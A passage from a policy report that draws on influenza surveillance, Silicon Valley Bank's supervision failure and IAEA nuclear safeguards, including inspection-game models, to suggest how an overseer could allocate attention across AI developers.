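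Zhang, Lopez-Gatell and colleagues (2013), in *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, reconstructed how laboratories then identified the virus. The Navy laboratory found the first unidentifiable sample on 1 April. The sample passed through two laboratories in Wisconsin before CDC identified it as a pig virus on 14 April, seven weeks after the earliest confirmed case in Mexico.

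Mexican officials had meanwhile noticed severe pneumonia in healthy young adults and sent an international alert on 12 April. They spoke to their American and Canadian counterparts four days later, but the Americans did not mention the new virus. Laboratories in the United States and Canada did not find it in Mexican samples until 23 April, at least a week after the Americans had learned of the virus and the Mexicans of the pneumonia cases.

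Zhang and colleagues estimate that the world could have raised the alarm about a week earlier at best, which would not have contained the virus. *The early molecular epidemiology of the swine-origin A/H1N1 human influenza pandemic* (Rambaut and Holmes, 2009) reports that by then it had been spreading unnoticed for up to three months. Early identification did help manufacturers have a vaccine ready partway through the second wave that autumn.

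The experts' focus on H5N1 still did some good, even though they predicted the wrong virus and the wrong continent. During the years of worry about bird flu, CDC had given public health laboratories across the country tests that could identify the known human subtypes. American, Canadian and Mexican officials had also agreed on ways to work together. These preparations provided equipment and contacts that were useful for any influenza virus.

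### A familiar virus in dairy cattle

The second surprise, unlike the first, came from a virus already on CDC's list. H5N1 had been in North American wild birds since late 2021, and CDC had scored the mink virus the year before the cattle outbreak. But authorities looked for H5N1 mainly in wild birds and poultry, and few experts expected it to spread among cows.

In early 2024, veterinarians in Texas noticed that dairy cows were eating less and giving less milk, and that cats on some of the same farms were dying. They sent samples to a university laboratory in Iowa, which found H5N1. The US agriculture department confirmed the finding on 25 March. Later genetic studies suggested that the virus had entered cattle around the end of 2023, so it had probably been spreading for two to four months before the confirmation.

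Cattle then became the main source of human H5N1 infections in the United States. Of 70 human cases in 2024 and 2025, the CDC linked 41 to cattle and 24 to poultry farms. A programme that monitored only poultry workers would have missed most of these cases.

Scoring the virus beforehand was still useful. CDC expected vaccine strains it had already recommended for related bird viruses to work against the cattle virus too. Knowing which virus to prepare for helped vaccine planning more than knowing which animal it would infect, though the animal mattered more for finding the outbreak.

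In December 2024 the agriculture department began testing raw milk nationwide. Milk from many farms passes through the same tanks and processing plants, so inspectors can find infected herds without predicting which farms will be infected next. Few herds now seem to be infected. FAO, WHO and WOAH (2026), the international agencies for food, human health and animal health, recorded nine H5N1 outbreaks in cattle worldwide from July 2025 through February 2026, compared with 1,204 in poultry. By late May, six months had passed since the last confirmed human case in the United States, according to the Center for Health Security (2026).

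Close monitoring does not prevent every surprise either. A new type of H5N1 seems to have circulated in North America before routine monitoring detected it (Zootecnica International, *Study suggests H5N1 D1.1 circulated before its first detection in North America*, 2026).

### Should scientists catalogue viruses in advance?

One response to such surprises is to look for every dangerous virus before it reaches people. From 2009 to 2020 the US government's PREDICT programme sampled wild animals in about 30 countries and found around a thousand new viruses. The proposed Global Virome Project would have searched for far more. Its supporters, Carroll, Daszak and colleagues, estimated in 2018 that between 631,000 and 827,000 unknown animal viruses could infect people. They thought that finding most of the unknown viruses would take ten years and cost about $1.2 billion, far less than a pandemic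 costs.

Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen (2018), in *Pandemics*, replied that such a catalogue would advance basic science but do little to prevent outbreaks. KFF's *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance* quotes their view that "no amount of DNA sequencing can tell us when or where" the next outbreak will appear. They wanted governments to spend the money on monitoring people, particularly where they have close contact with animals, so that doctors could identify a new infection quickly.

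Much of their case rests on how rare dangerous viruses are. Suppose that 10 of 631,000 viruses will cause serious outbreaks, and that scientists have a method, far more accurate than any real one, that flags 90% of the dangerous viruses and only 1% of the rest. It would flag 9 dangerous viruses and about 6,300 harmless ones, so only about one flagged virus in 700 would be dangerous.

Supporters of virus discovery answer that a catalogue would help in other ways, by improving diagnostic tests and narrowing down where to look. They have some evidence for the second claim. In the National Academies' *Forecasting, Surveillance, and Early Warning* (2026), a record of a scientific workshop, the ecologist Barbara Han describes models that used the traits of bat species to predict which ones carry relatives of Ebola. Researchers then found new viruses in the predicted species, including Bombali virus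 in Sierra Leone. But nobody has linked Bombali to any human illness. The models helped researchers find viruses, which is easier than predicting which ones will cause an outbreak.

At the same workshop, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that a system for detecting new threats should deliberately take more samples in high-risk places, and that its samples need not represent the whole population. This combines the two positions, since the system would use forecasts to decide where to sample and general tests to look for any threat there.

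COVID-19 provided evidence for both sides of the argument. PREDICT had spent ten years looking for coronaviruses and other virus families without finding the virus that caused the pandemic. But vaccine designers had already learned from research on MERS, a related coronavirus, how to stabilise the protein their vaccines would use. The US government began a successor to PREDICT in 2021 but closed it in 2023, after critics warned that collecting unknown viruses could itself start an outbreak.

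In 2024 the World Health Organization moved towards preparing for whole families of viruses. More than 200 scientists assessed 1,652 pathogens for its *Pathogens prioritization*, which recommends studying a few prototype pathogens. These are well-understood members of a family, and researchers could adapt their vaccines and tests to a relative. Nobody has to predict which relative will emerge, but someone has to notice when one has, so the surveillance that Holmes and colleagues wanted becomes more useful.

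### Scoring AI developers or watching the points they pass through

An overseer could adapt CDC's tool to AI fairly easily. The emergence score would measure the risk that a developer reaches a dangerous capability, and the impact score would measure the harm if it did. Computing power and new training methods would count mainly towards emergence. The number of users, the quality of the safeguards and whether anyone can download the model would count mainly towards impact.

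The argument from numbers is much weaker for AI developers, because there are at most a few hundred serious ones, compared with hundreds of thousands of viruses. If 5 of 200 developers will become important, a method with the same error rates would flag four or five of them and two others. Nobody has a method that accurate for developers either, but even a much less accurate one could produce a list short enough to check.

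A score still cannot cover developers that nobody has thought of. To find them, an overseer can watch the points that almost any newly important developer has to pass through.

| Point of passage | When it gives warning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large chip purchases | Usually months before training | Small clusters, resold or smuggled chips |
| Large cloud contracts | Weeks or months before training | Developers with their own chips, contracts split between providers |
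| Model releases | After the capability exists | Models that a developer uses only internally |

The Navy laboratory's rule for influenza would suit all three. The laboratory sent on any sample that matched no known type, so it did not have to know what it was looking for. Chip sellers and cloud companies could report any customer above a certain size that was not already on the overseer's list. Most of these customers would turn out to be banks, carmakers or weather services, so the next step should be as simple as a phone call. For releases, the overseer could run a short automatic test on every new downloadable model and examine only those that scored close to the leading models.

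Unlike viruses, developers can avoid detection on purpose, for instance by buying chips through several companies. DeepSeek needed so few chips that it might have passed the first two points unnoticed without trying to hide, but its preview of R1 would have shown up at the third.

How much to spend on each approach depends on how often the next important developer is already on the list. Suppose that scoring and following listed developers catches 90% of important changes at those developers, that watching points of passage catches 40% of important changes at any developer, and that the two methods fail independently.

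| Newly important developers already on the list | Caught by the list alone | Caught by points of passage alone | Caught by both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 40% | 89% |
| 60% | 54% | 40% | 72% |
| 30% | 27% | 40% | 56% |

Watching points of passage adds 8 percentage points when the list is good and 29 when it is poor. An overseer could estimate which row applies by recording whether each developer that becomes important was already on the list. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had all released models well before they led the Chinese field, so a long list would probably have included them, but a list short enough for a few people to score carefully might not have.

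The cattle outbreak has a parallel in AI. A known model can become dangerous in unexpected hands, for example when someone removes the safeguards from a downloadable model and many people start using the altered version. This would not change the original developer's score. Checking the most downloaded altered versions on the main hosting platforms would work somewhat like testing milk, because copies made by many different people pass through those few platforms.

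An overseer can also borrow the idea of prototypes by preparing for kinds of danger instead of particular companies. It could keep tests for hacking and for help with biological weapons ready to run on any model, and a list of people to warn if the results are bad. CAISI and AISI could hardly have assessed Kimi K3 so quickly if they had only started designing tests when Moonshot announced the model.

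## Silicon Valley Bank: a firm that outgrew its supervision

Ready-made tests help only if an overseer can quickly move staff to whichever developer has become important. American bank supervisors struggled to move staff quickly to Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was its main federal supervisor and published a critical review of its own work that April.

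The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to take out another $100 billion the day after.

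### How the bank changed groups

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review explains that it sorts American banks by total assets:

- Community banks have less than $10 billion.
- Regional banks have between $10 billion and $100 billion.
- Large banks have $100 billion or more.
- The banks whose failure could threaten the whole financial system form a separate group.

Large banks face stricter rules, and each has a dedicated team of examiners that follows it all year. Examiners for regional banks mostly come from a shared pool.

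Until July 2018, the threshold between regional and large banks was $50 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank had reached about that size by the end of 2017, and its managers had begun to discuss the move to large-bank supervision with examiners. Congress then relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks and the Federal Reserve raised the threshold to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years.

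| End of year | Total assets | Supervision during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $50 billion | Regional group |
| 2018 | about $57 billion | Regional group, line raised to $100 billion |
| 2019 | $71 billion | Regional group, 7,919 hours |
| 2020 | $113 billion | Regional group, 6,872 hours |
| 2021 | $211 billion | Moved to the large-bank group |
| 2022 | $212 billion | Large-bank group, 24,719 hours |

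The hours come from the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The 2018 asset figure is calculated from the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, which reports that the bank grew 271% over the next three years, compared with 29% for the whole industry.

The Federal Reserve's review dates the bank's move to a new supervisory group to February 2021. The inspector general dates it to June, when the bank's average assets over four quarters passed $100 billion. The regional supervision team had about eight people, though the inspector general counts only a team leader and three or four dedicated staff. In March 2021 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco asked for 12 more people, to make a team of 20. It had approval for all 12 by June, but according to the Federal Reserve only 15 full-time staff were in place in December 2022.

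The new team issued its first full ratings on 17 August 2022, 18 months after the change of group counting from the earlier date, or 14 months counting from the later one. The bank failed less than seven months after the ratings were issued.

### Three separate failures

The review found that supervisors were late to move Silicon Valley Bank to closer supervision, that they were slow to act on problems they knew about, and that the rules had become weaker. Only the late move to closer supervision was mainly a failure to allocate attention.

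Supervisors spent less time on Silicon Valley Bank while it was growing fastest. The hours scheduled for supervising it fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the pandemic began, the Federal Reserve ranked banks by how badly it might hurt their customers. The bank's technology customers looked safer than hotels and restaurants, so examiners cancelled five planned examinations of the bank.

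A scoring model also recommended how many hours of supervision each bank should get. For Silicon Valley Bank it recommended 4,870 hours in 2019 and 3,920 in 2020. About 1% of that time, 50 hours each year, was for liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it. Liquidity was the problem that brought the bank down. An official told the Federal Reserve OIG that the model's designers had tested it only on community banks. The regional team exceeded the recommended hours, but some staff believed they had to stay close to them.

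Supervisors could see the bank approaching the $100 billion threshold for large-bank supervision. They did little to prepare because senior officials worried about seeming to impose large-bank rules early. Staff described the sudden change in supervision as a "cliff effect". Even after the bank crossed the threshold, it was in the large-bank category with the fewest examination resources, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

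Supervisors were also slow to act on problems they already knew about. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In late 2021 the new team considered giving the bank's governance a failing grade, but officials decided they needed more evidence because the regional team had recently rated the bank satisfactory. After the August 2022 ratings, supervisors began drafting an agreement that would have required improvements, but they had not delivered it when the bank failed the following March.

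In June 2022, a separate surveillance team identified the bank as having some of the largest unrealised losses on bonds. The bank's supervisors proposed an in-depth review of its interest rate risk, but they dealt with governance first and scheduled the review for May 2023. The bank failed before then, so much of what the supervisors learned in 2022 had little effect.

The weaker rules would have mattered even with perfect supervision. Under the rules in force before 2019, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and would have had to respond. It met its capital requirements from 2017 to 2022, as the Federal Reserve notes, but the newer rules let it leave unrealised losses on its bonds out of the calculation. The American Action Forum, a think tank, puts more of the blame on inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. Both explanations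 can be true, since rising rates caused the losses and stricter rules might have left the bank better able to absorb them.

It is hard to know how much it would have helped to move the bank to closer supervision earlier. The review warns against being too precise about how much each cause contributed to a single event. A full supervisory team in early 2021 would probably have found the weaknesses sooner, but it might still have hesitated to act on them.

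### What supervisors' hours achieve

*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) provides better evidence on the value of supervisors' attention. It examines the hours that Federal Reserve staff recorded for about 770 banking companies from 1998 to 2014. The companies each had at least $1 billion in assets and received an average of about 1,500 hours a year.

Hours rose roughly in proportion to a bank's size. They also rose with risk, which supervisors rate from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A bank rated 3 received about 3.7 times as many hours as a bank of the same size rated 1.

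This makes the effect of supervision hard to measure. Supervisors spend more time on troubled banks, so a simple comparison could suggest that supervision causes trouble. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore looked for differences in hours that had little to do with a bank's own risk:

- Banks received fewer hours when other banks in the same Federal Reserve district needed more.
- The largest banks in each district received 86% more hours than similar banks that were not among the largest in theirs.
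- Many small banks had examinations only every other year, so their hours rose and fell on a predictable schedule.

Using these differences, they estimated that doubling the hours supervisors spent on a bank lowered its chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. For banks rated 4 or 5, the reduction was 8 points. Severe stress meant failure or a rating of 4 or 5, so supervisors' own ratings partly determined the outcome. But the effects were also large for bank failures and low profits. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) linked 20% more supervisory hours to earnings 9% to 10% less volatile.

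To judge how supervisors divided their time, Eisenbach and colleagues assumed that they were trying to minimise

sum over all banks of W × P(H)

without exceeding a fixed total of hours. Here H is the hours a bank receives, P is its probability of distress given those hours, and W is how much supervisors care about that bank. At the best allocation, one more hour would reduce the weighted risk by the same amount at every bank. If it would do more good at one bank than at another, supervisors should move it.

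A bank that is 10% larger needs only about 6% more hours of supervision for the same effect on its risk. By that estimate, Silicon Valley Bank needed about 10,500 hours in 2020 to match its supervision in 2019, but received about a third less than that. In 2022 it needed about 15,300 hours and received almost 25,000. The calculation applies an average from earlier years to one unusual bank, but it suggests that the bank had too little supervision while it was growing and that the extra hours came after most of the risk had built up.

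After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about 50% and shifted its focus towards larger banks. The study also found that supervisory hours at banks with less than $10 billion in assets still fell by more than 20%, after accounting for size and risk. Risk declined at large banks but rose by more at small ones, so the average bank became riskier. The shift may have been reasonable anyway, because the failure of a large bank does much more damage.

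Eisenbach (2016) reports that when a distressed bank needs extra supervisory hours, supervisors take them from small banks rather than large ones. An AI overseer that responded to every incident by taking staff away from minor developers would know least about the developers that might include the next DeepSeek. An overseer that cannot order developers to fix the problems it finds should also expect less benefit from each hour than these estimates suggest.

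### Changes since 2025

After the bank's failure, the Federal Reserve promised its inspector general that it would issue new guidance by the end of 2024 on moving banks between supervisory groups and on how quickly to form new teams. In late 2025, under new leadership, it told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30% by the end of 2026.

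The new focus addresses one criticism of Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, who were examining governance while the bank's bond losses grew. But governance problems were also among the earliest warnings, so examiners who play them down may take longer to notice a weak bank. With fewer staff, supervisors also have less spare capacity when a bank suddenly grows, so early preparation matters more.

The Federal Reserve also changed its ratings in 2025 so that a single deficient grade no longer prevents a large banking company from counting as well managed. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had only one deficient grade in August 2022, so it would have counted as well managed under the new system, although the bank itself also had a poor rating that could have brought restrictions. For an AI overseer, moving staff sooner achieves little if their findings have weaker consequences.

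### Supervising AI developers continuously

Some researchers want governments to supervise AI developers much as they supervise large banks. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion over how to use it. The law would forbid companies to train models above a compute threshold unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, attend meetings and interview employees. They might start by spreading good safety practices between companies, and later delay a release or revoke a licence if they found a serious danger.

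The main argument for supervision is that nobody yet knows which detailed rules AI needs. Supervisors can learn as the technology changes, and can see models that a company uses internally but has not announced. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's longer paper, limits the case for supervision to situations where no other kind of regulation would work, the goal justifies the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal.

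A more demanding version, dedicated continuous supervision, would assign staff to follow one developer full time. Its supporters argue that companies can prepare for a predictable inspection but not for staff who can ask about anything. They also point out that a dangerous model may be in use inside a company well before release. Staff who know the company would know better whom to ask and which answers sound wrong.

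The regional team examined Silicon Valley Bank's governance in 2019 but didn't discover that executives' bonuses took almost no account of risk. The large-bank team found the problem in 2022. This offers some support for using dedicated staff but doesn't prove that they were the reason, because the large-bank team may have benefited from different expertise as well as more time.

Supervising a firm in depth takes many people, however. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking companies. The EU's AI Office has about 40 people working on safety, enough for two such teams and little else. If it instead assigned a lead and a deputy to each of six developers, 28 people would remain to run tests and watch everyone else. This seems better for a small overseer, since someone would know each important developer well and most of the staff could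 still be reassigned.

Dedicated staff may also come to see things the company's way, or hope to work there later. This risk, known as regulatory capture, is greater in AI because companies pay much more than governments. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco while it supervised his bank. The inspector general heard of no case in which he influenced supervision, and the rules barred directors from taking part in it. But when the bank's ratings were about to fall, officials considered removing him and decided against it, partly because his departure might have revealed the bank's condition.

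Bank supervisors try to limit capture by rotating staff between firms and examining the same subject at several firms at once. An AI overseer could have its shared pool of staff run the same containment test at every leading developer. If one developer did worse than the others, its lead supervisor would have to explain why, even if they had become too trusting of it.

Slow reassignment may be the most serious drawback for AI oversight. The San Francisco branch waited about three months for approval of all its new posts and took more than a year to fill them. Z.ai, by contrast, went from GLM-5.2 to the much more capable GLM-5.3 in 59 days. Dedicated teams can also be hard to break up when a developer becomes less important, because their knowledge of one company is less useful elsewhere.

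### Starting before the line

A fixed line, such as the compute tiers in the EU's AI Act, shows where closer supervision begins but not when to start preparing for it. That depends on how fast a firm is growing and how long the overseer needs. If A is the firm's current size, G is the factor by which it grows in a year, T is the preparation time in years and L is the line, preparation should start when

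A × G^T ≥ L

At the end of 2019, Silicon Valley Bank had $71 billion in assets and had grown by about 25% in a year. Its supervisors later needed roughly 18 months to request and build a new team. Over those 18 months, the rule projects growth to 71 × 1.25^1.5, or about $99 billion, so preparation would probably have started early in 2020, a year before supervisors actually requested staff.

One official suggested to the inspector general that growing banks should get extra expertise when they reach $75 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank would have got it at a similar date under that rule. But a bank growing by 5% a year would take almost six years to go from $75 billion to $100 billion, so its new team would be ready far too early.

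Even the growth rule would have been late, because the bank's growth accelerated and it passed $100 billion before the end of 2020. The less time an overseer needs to prepare, the less likely a firm's growth is to accelerate unexpectedly in the meantime. The table shows how close a firm can get to the threshold before the overseer has to start preparing.

| Growth in a year | 3 months to prepare | 6 months to prepare | 18 months to prepare |
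|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 95% | 87% |
| 60%, like the bank in 2020 | 89% | 79% | 49% |
| Doubling | 84% | 71% | 35% |
| Fivefold | 67% | 45% | 9% |

If developers' training compute grew fivefold each year and the overseer needed 18 months to prepare, it would have to start preparing for every developer that had reached 9% of the threshold. That would probably be too many. The overseer would do better to shorten the preparation time by keeping some trained staff free to move, agreeing on access in advance and letting managers reassign people without waiting for a new budget.

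Very fast growth should also justify closer attention on its own, even when a developer is far from the line. A director of Silicon Valley Bank told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth, and security and testing may lag in the same way at an AI developer that triples its staff and computing power in a year. The overseer could look more closely at any developer growing at least twice as fast as its peers. This rule would also need a minimum size, since a start-up can double from almost nothing.

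Compute shouldn't be the only measure of size, because DeepSeek would have stayed below the line. User numbers and benchmark scores could serve as alternative triggers. Benchmark scores usually rise by points rather than percentages, so the overseer would estimate the time left by dividing the points remaining by the points gained each month. A developer 8 points below the line and gaining 2 a month would reach it in four months. If preparation takes three months, the overseer should start within a month.

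Preparation should be modest enough that a false alarm does little harm. The overseer could name a future lead, have current and future staff run one test together, and find out what access the developer would give. None of this imposes the stricter rules early, and the law should make that clear, because uncertainty on that point held back the bank's supervisors.

The new team should also reassess the developer from scratch by a fixed date, without having to justify any change from the old rating. At Silicon Valley Bank, a satisfactory rating from a team used to smaller banks made it harder for the large-bank team to act on the problems it found.

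## Nuclear safeguards: dividing inspections among states that may cheat

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, carries out safeguards, which are checks that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. A country that wants a secret nuclear weapon hides its work, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could see how fast the bank was growing. Such a country can also study the inspectors' habits before deciding where to cheat, so the IAEA has to divide its inspections with this in mind.

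### Inspecting what countries declare

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, 2024). Each country declares its material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the declaration.

From the late 1980s the IAEA followed a rulebook called the Safeguards Criteria. The rulebook set how often and how thoroughly inspectors checked each type of facility, depending on the amount and type of material there, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The basic unit is a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The IAEA aimed to detect the loss of a significant quantity within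 a time that depended on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 1 year |

The rulebook also set the chance of detection at 20%, 50% or 90%, with higher targets for material closer to weapons use.

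With checks every three months, a country with twenty power reactors, each storing used fuel, would need about 80 checks a year, while a country with one would need four. Much of the effort therefore went to countries with large civil industries, such as Canada, Germany and Japan. The rule was easy to apply and hard to call unfair, since two countries with the same material got much the same inspections. But each country decided what to declare, so a country that cheated could influence how closely the Agency inspected it.

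### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the fuel of its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found none missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been secretly working for years to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter. In 1990 Iraq had also begun a crash programme to make a bomb from its declared reactor fuel, but the war interrupted it.

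More inspections of the declared fuel would have done little to reveal the secret plants. Suppose a cheating country has a 20% chance of using declared material and an 80% chance of using secret plants. If inspectors detect 90% of cheating with declared material and none at secret plants, they have an 18% chance of catching the country. Perfect checks of declared material would raise that to 20%. Keeping those checks as they are and adding a 10% chance of finding the secret plants would raise it to 26%.

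In 1992 the board of governors reaffirmed the Agency's right to check that countries with comprehensive agreements had placed all their nuclear material under safeguards. Inspectors still needed better ways to look for undeclared material, and in 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol. A country that adopts it also reports its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make certain equipment, and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at a day's notice.

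If the Agency finds no sign of diverted material or secret activities, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It can then reduce routine inspections there, which gives countries a reason to accept the protocol and frees inspectors for countries the Agency knows less about.

### Judging a country as a whole

The Agency calls its present method the state-level concept. For each country, a team of specialists considers all of the country's nuclear activities together, using its declarations, inspection results, satellite images, scientific publications and information from other governments.

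For a country with a comprehensive agreement, the team starts by listing the technically plausible ways the country could get material for a weapon. In one of the Agency's examples, a country has a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. It could take uranium from the plant, shape it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate them in the reactor and extract the plutonium in another secret facility. The Agency sets an objective for detecting each of the four steps.

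The Agency doesn't have to be very good at detecting any single step. If it has an independent 30% chance of noticing each of four steps, it will notice at least one 76% of the time. A step that several routes share deserves more attention, because watching it covers all of those routes. The Agency takes this into account when it sets priorities.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the current version. Analysts estimate how long each route would take and classify it as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). Short routes and those that involve sensitive material get higher detection targets. The team then chooses inspections and desk research to meet these targets, combining purposes in one visit where possible.

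By mid-2025 the Agency had applied this version to 45 countries. The expected number of visits each year rose slightly for a few of them and stayed the same or fell for the rest. This is weak evidence about how well the method works, since all 45 already had the broader conclusion and the Agency wanted to stay within its existing resources. The Agency was still adapting the method for countries where it had not ruled out secret activities, which are presumably the ones where better targeting matters most.

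### How far the inspections stretch

Japan's nuclear regulator summarised the results of the Agency's latest annual statement, which covers 2025. The table regroups the regulator's figures.

| Countries | Number | What the Agency concluded for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol, search for secret activities complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| Additional Protocol, search continuing | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
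| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Iran | 1 | No conclusion for some sites attacked in June 2025 |
| Outdated agreements for countries with little material | 11 | No conclusion |
| Nuclear-armed treaty members | 5 | Material at selected sites remained in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| Countries outside the treaty with limited agreements | 3 | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful use |

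These 190 countries exclude North Korea, where the Agency cannot inspect.

In 2025 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and collected almost 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The Agency also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 satellite images. It reported doing such work at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. The regular safeguards budget has recently been roughly €150 million a year. The head of safeguards said that finances are under more strain than ever, according to Madden's *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* (2026).

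IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days on safeguards work in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Spread over 1,300 locations, that is about 11 days each, or 3% of the year. Some of those days were probably spent travelling, because the IAEA's definition includes travel, according to *IAEA 2024年版保障措置声明* (2026), a summary by Japan's atomic energy research agency, JAEA. Cameras and seals cover part of the rest of the year, but mainly at declared sites.

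The 2014 document gives a rare breakdown of spending by type of country.

| Countries in 2014 | Share of safeguarded material | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|
| 53 with reduced inspections after a broader conclusion | 75% | about 50% |
| 54 with an Additional Protocol but no broader conclusion | about 2% | about 8% |
| 55 with only a comprehensive agreement | 2% | more than 20% |

The Agency spent about 15 times as much per unit of material on the last group as on the first. Part of the gap probably reflects the unusually heavy monitoring of Iran, which was in the last group. Even a country with little material also needs some minimum amount of work. Still, the Agency had clearly moved a long way from dividing effort by declared material.

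### Choosing inspections when the other side responds

Epidemiologists' methods assume that the disease does not react to the surveillance plan, but a country or an AI developer might. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation. In Avenhaus (2004), *Applications of Inspection Games*, the inspector aims first to deter cheating and, if that fails, to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest probability.

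*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications in arms control, insurance, accounting and environmental monitoring. It treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing to cases where the party being tested has a stake in the result and can choose the form of cheating that the test is least likely to reveal.

Suppose undetected cheating gains a country g, detected cheating costs it c, and inspectors visit with probability p. If a visit always reveals cheating, the country's expected gain is

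(1 − p) × g − p × c

Cheating doesn't pay when this is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ g / (g + c)

If a country would gain 4 by cheating undetected and lose 12 if caught, a 25% chance of inspection is enough to deter it. The required chance depends on those two amounts, not on how likely the inspectors think the country is to cheat.

Suppose a country has five sites, could cheat at any one of them each month, and would lose 12 if caught. Inspectors can make only one or two visits a month.

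| Site | Gain from undetected cheating | Chance of a visit needed to deter | Chance with two visits | Chance with one visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 50% | 62.5% | 41% |
| B | 8 | 40% | 50% | 29% |
| C | 4 | 25% | 31.25% | 12% |
| D | 4 | 25% | 31.25% | 12% |
| E | 3 | 20% | 25% | 6% |
| **Total** | | **160%** | **200%** | **100%** |

The required chances of a visit add up to 160%, or an average of 1.6 visits a month. Two random visits a month can therefore deter cheating at all five sites, even though three go unvisited each month. If the inspectors always went to A and B, the two most tempting sites, a country that noticed the pattern could cheat at C or D and be sure of gaining 4.

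One visit a month is too few to deter cheating at every site, but choosing the site at random still reduces what the country can expect to gain. If inspectors always visited A, the country would gain 8 by cheating at B. With the split in the last column, its expected gain is about 2.1 at every site. Visiting any site more often would mean visiting another less often, which would make cheating there more attractive.

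Better inspections and heavier penalties can reduce the number of visits an overseer needs. If each visit detects only 80% of cheating, the required chances of inspection rise to a total of 200%, so two visits are just enough. If the penalty falls from 12 to 3, the overseer needs more than three visits a month, even if every visit detects all cheating.

### Keeping an inspection in reserve

The timing of inspections also has to be unpredictable. Suppose a country gains 1 if it cheats at a site undetected and loses 3 if it is caught, and inspectors have one visit to use over two months. The country sees when they use it.

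If the inspectors visit in the first month with probability q, the country can expect to gain 1 − 4q by cheating that month. If it waits, it can expect to gain q, because it can cheat safely in the second month if the visit is already over, and otherwise it stays honest because the inspectors are certain to come. The inspectors do best by making the two options equal, at q = 20%. The country can still expect to gain 0.2 from cheating, and a higher q would only make waiting more attractive.

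A separate random draw each month, with a 25% chance of a visit, makes cheating unprofitable in both months. Inspectors make half a visit on average over the two months, but one time in 16 they have to visit twice. Deterrence in the second month requires that a site inspected in the first can be inspected again, so an overseer with a fixed quota of one visit per site cannot deter cheating this way.

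The Agency makes its inspections unpredictable in several ways. In 2014 it had short-notice inspections at 46 facilities, and arrangements for unannounced ones at 50. At some plants, operators submit time-stamped electronic records of their activities to a "mailbox" and cannot withdraw them. Operators therefore have to commit to an account before they know whether inspectors will check it, which makes a few random checks much more useful.

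Only the timing and location of visits need to be secret. Deterrence works better if everyone knows the approximate chance of an inspection, because a country that wrongly believes nobody will come may cheat. The formula also assumes that the country weighs gains and losses fairly accurately. A government that thinks a bomb is essential to its survival may accept almost any penalty, and then inspectors can only try to detect the programme quickly.

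### The dispute over treating countries differently

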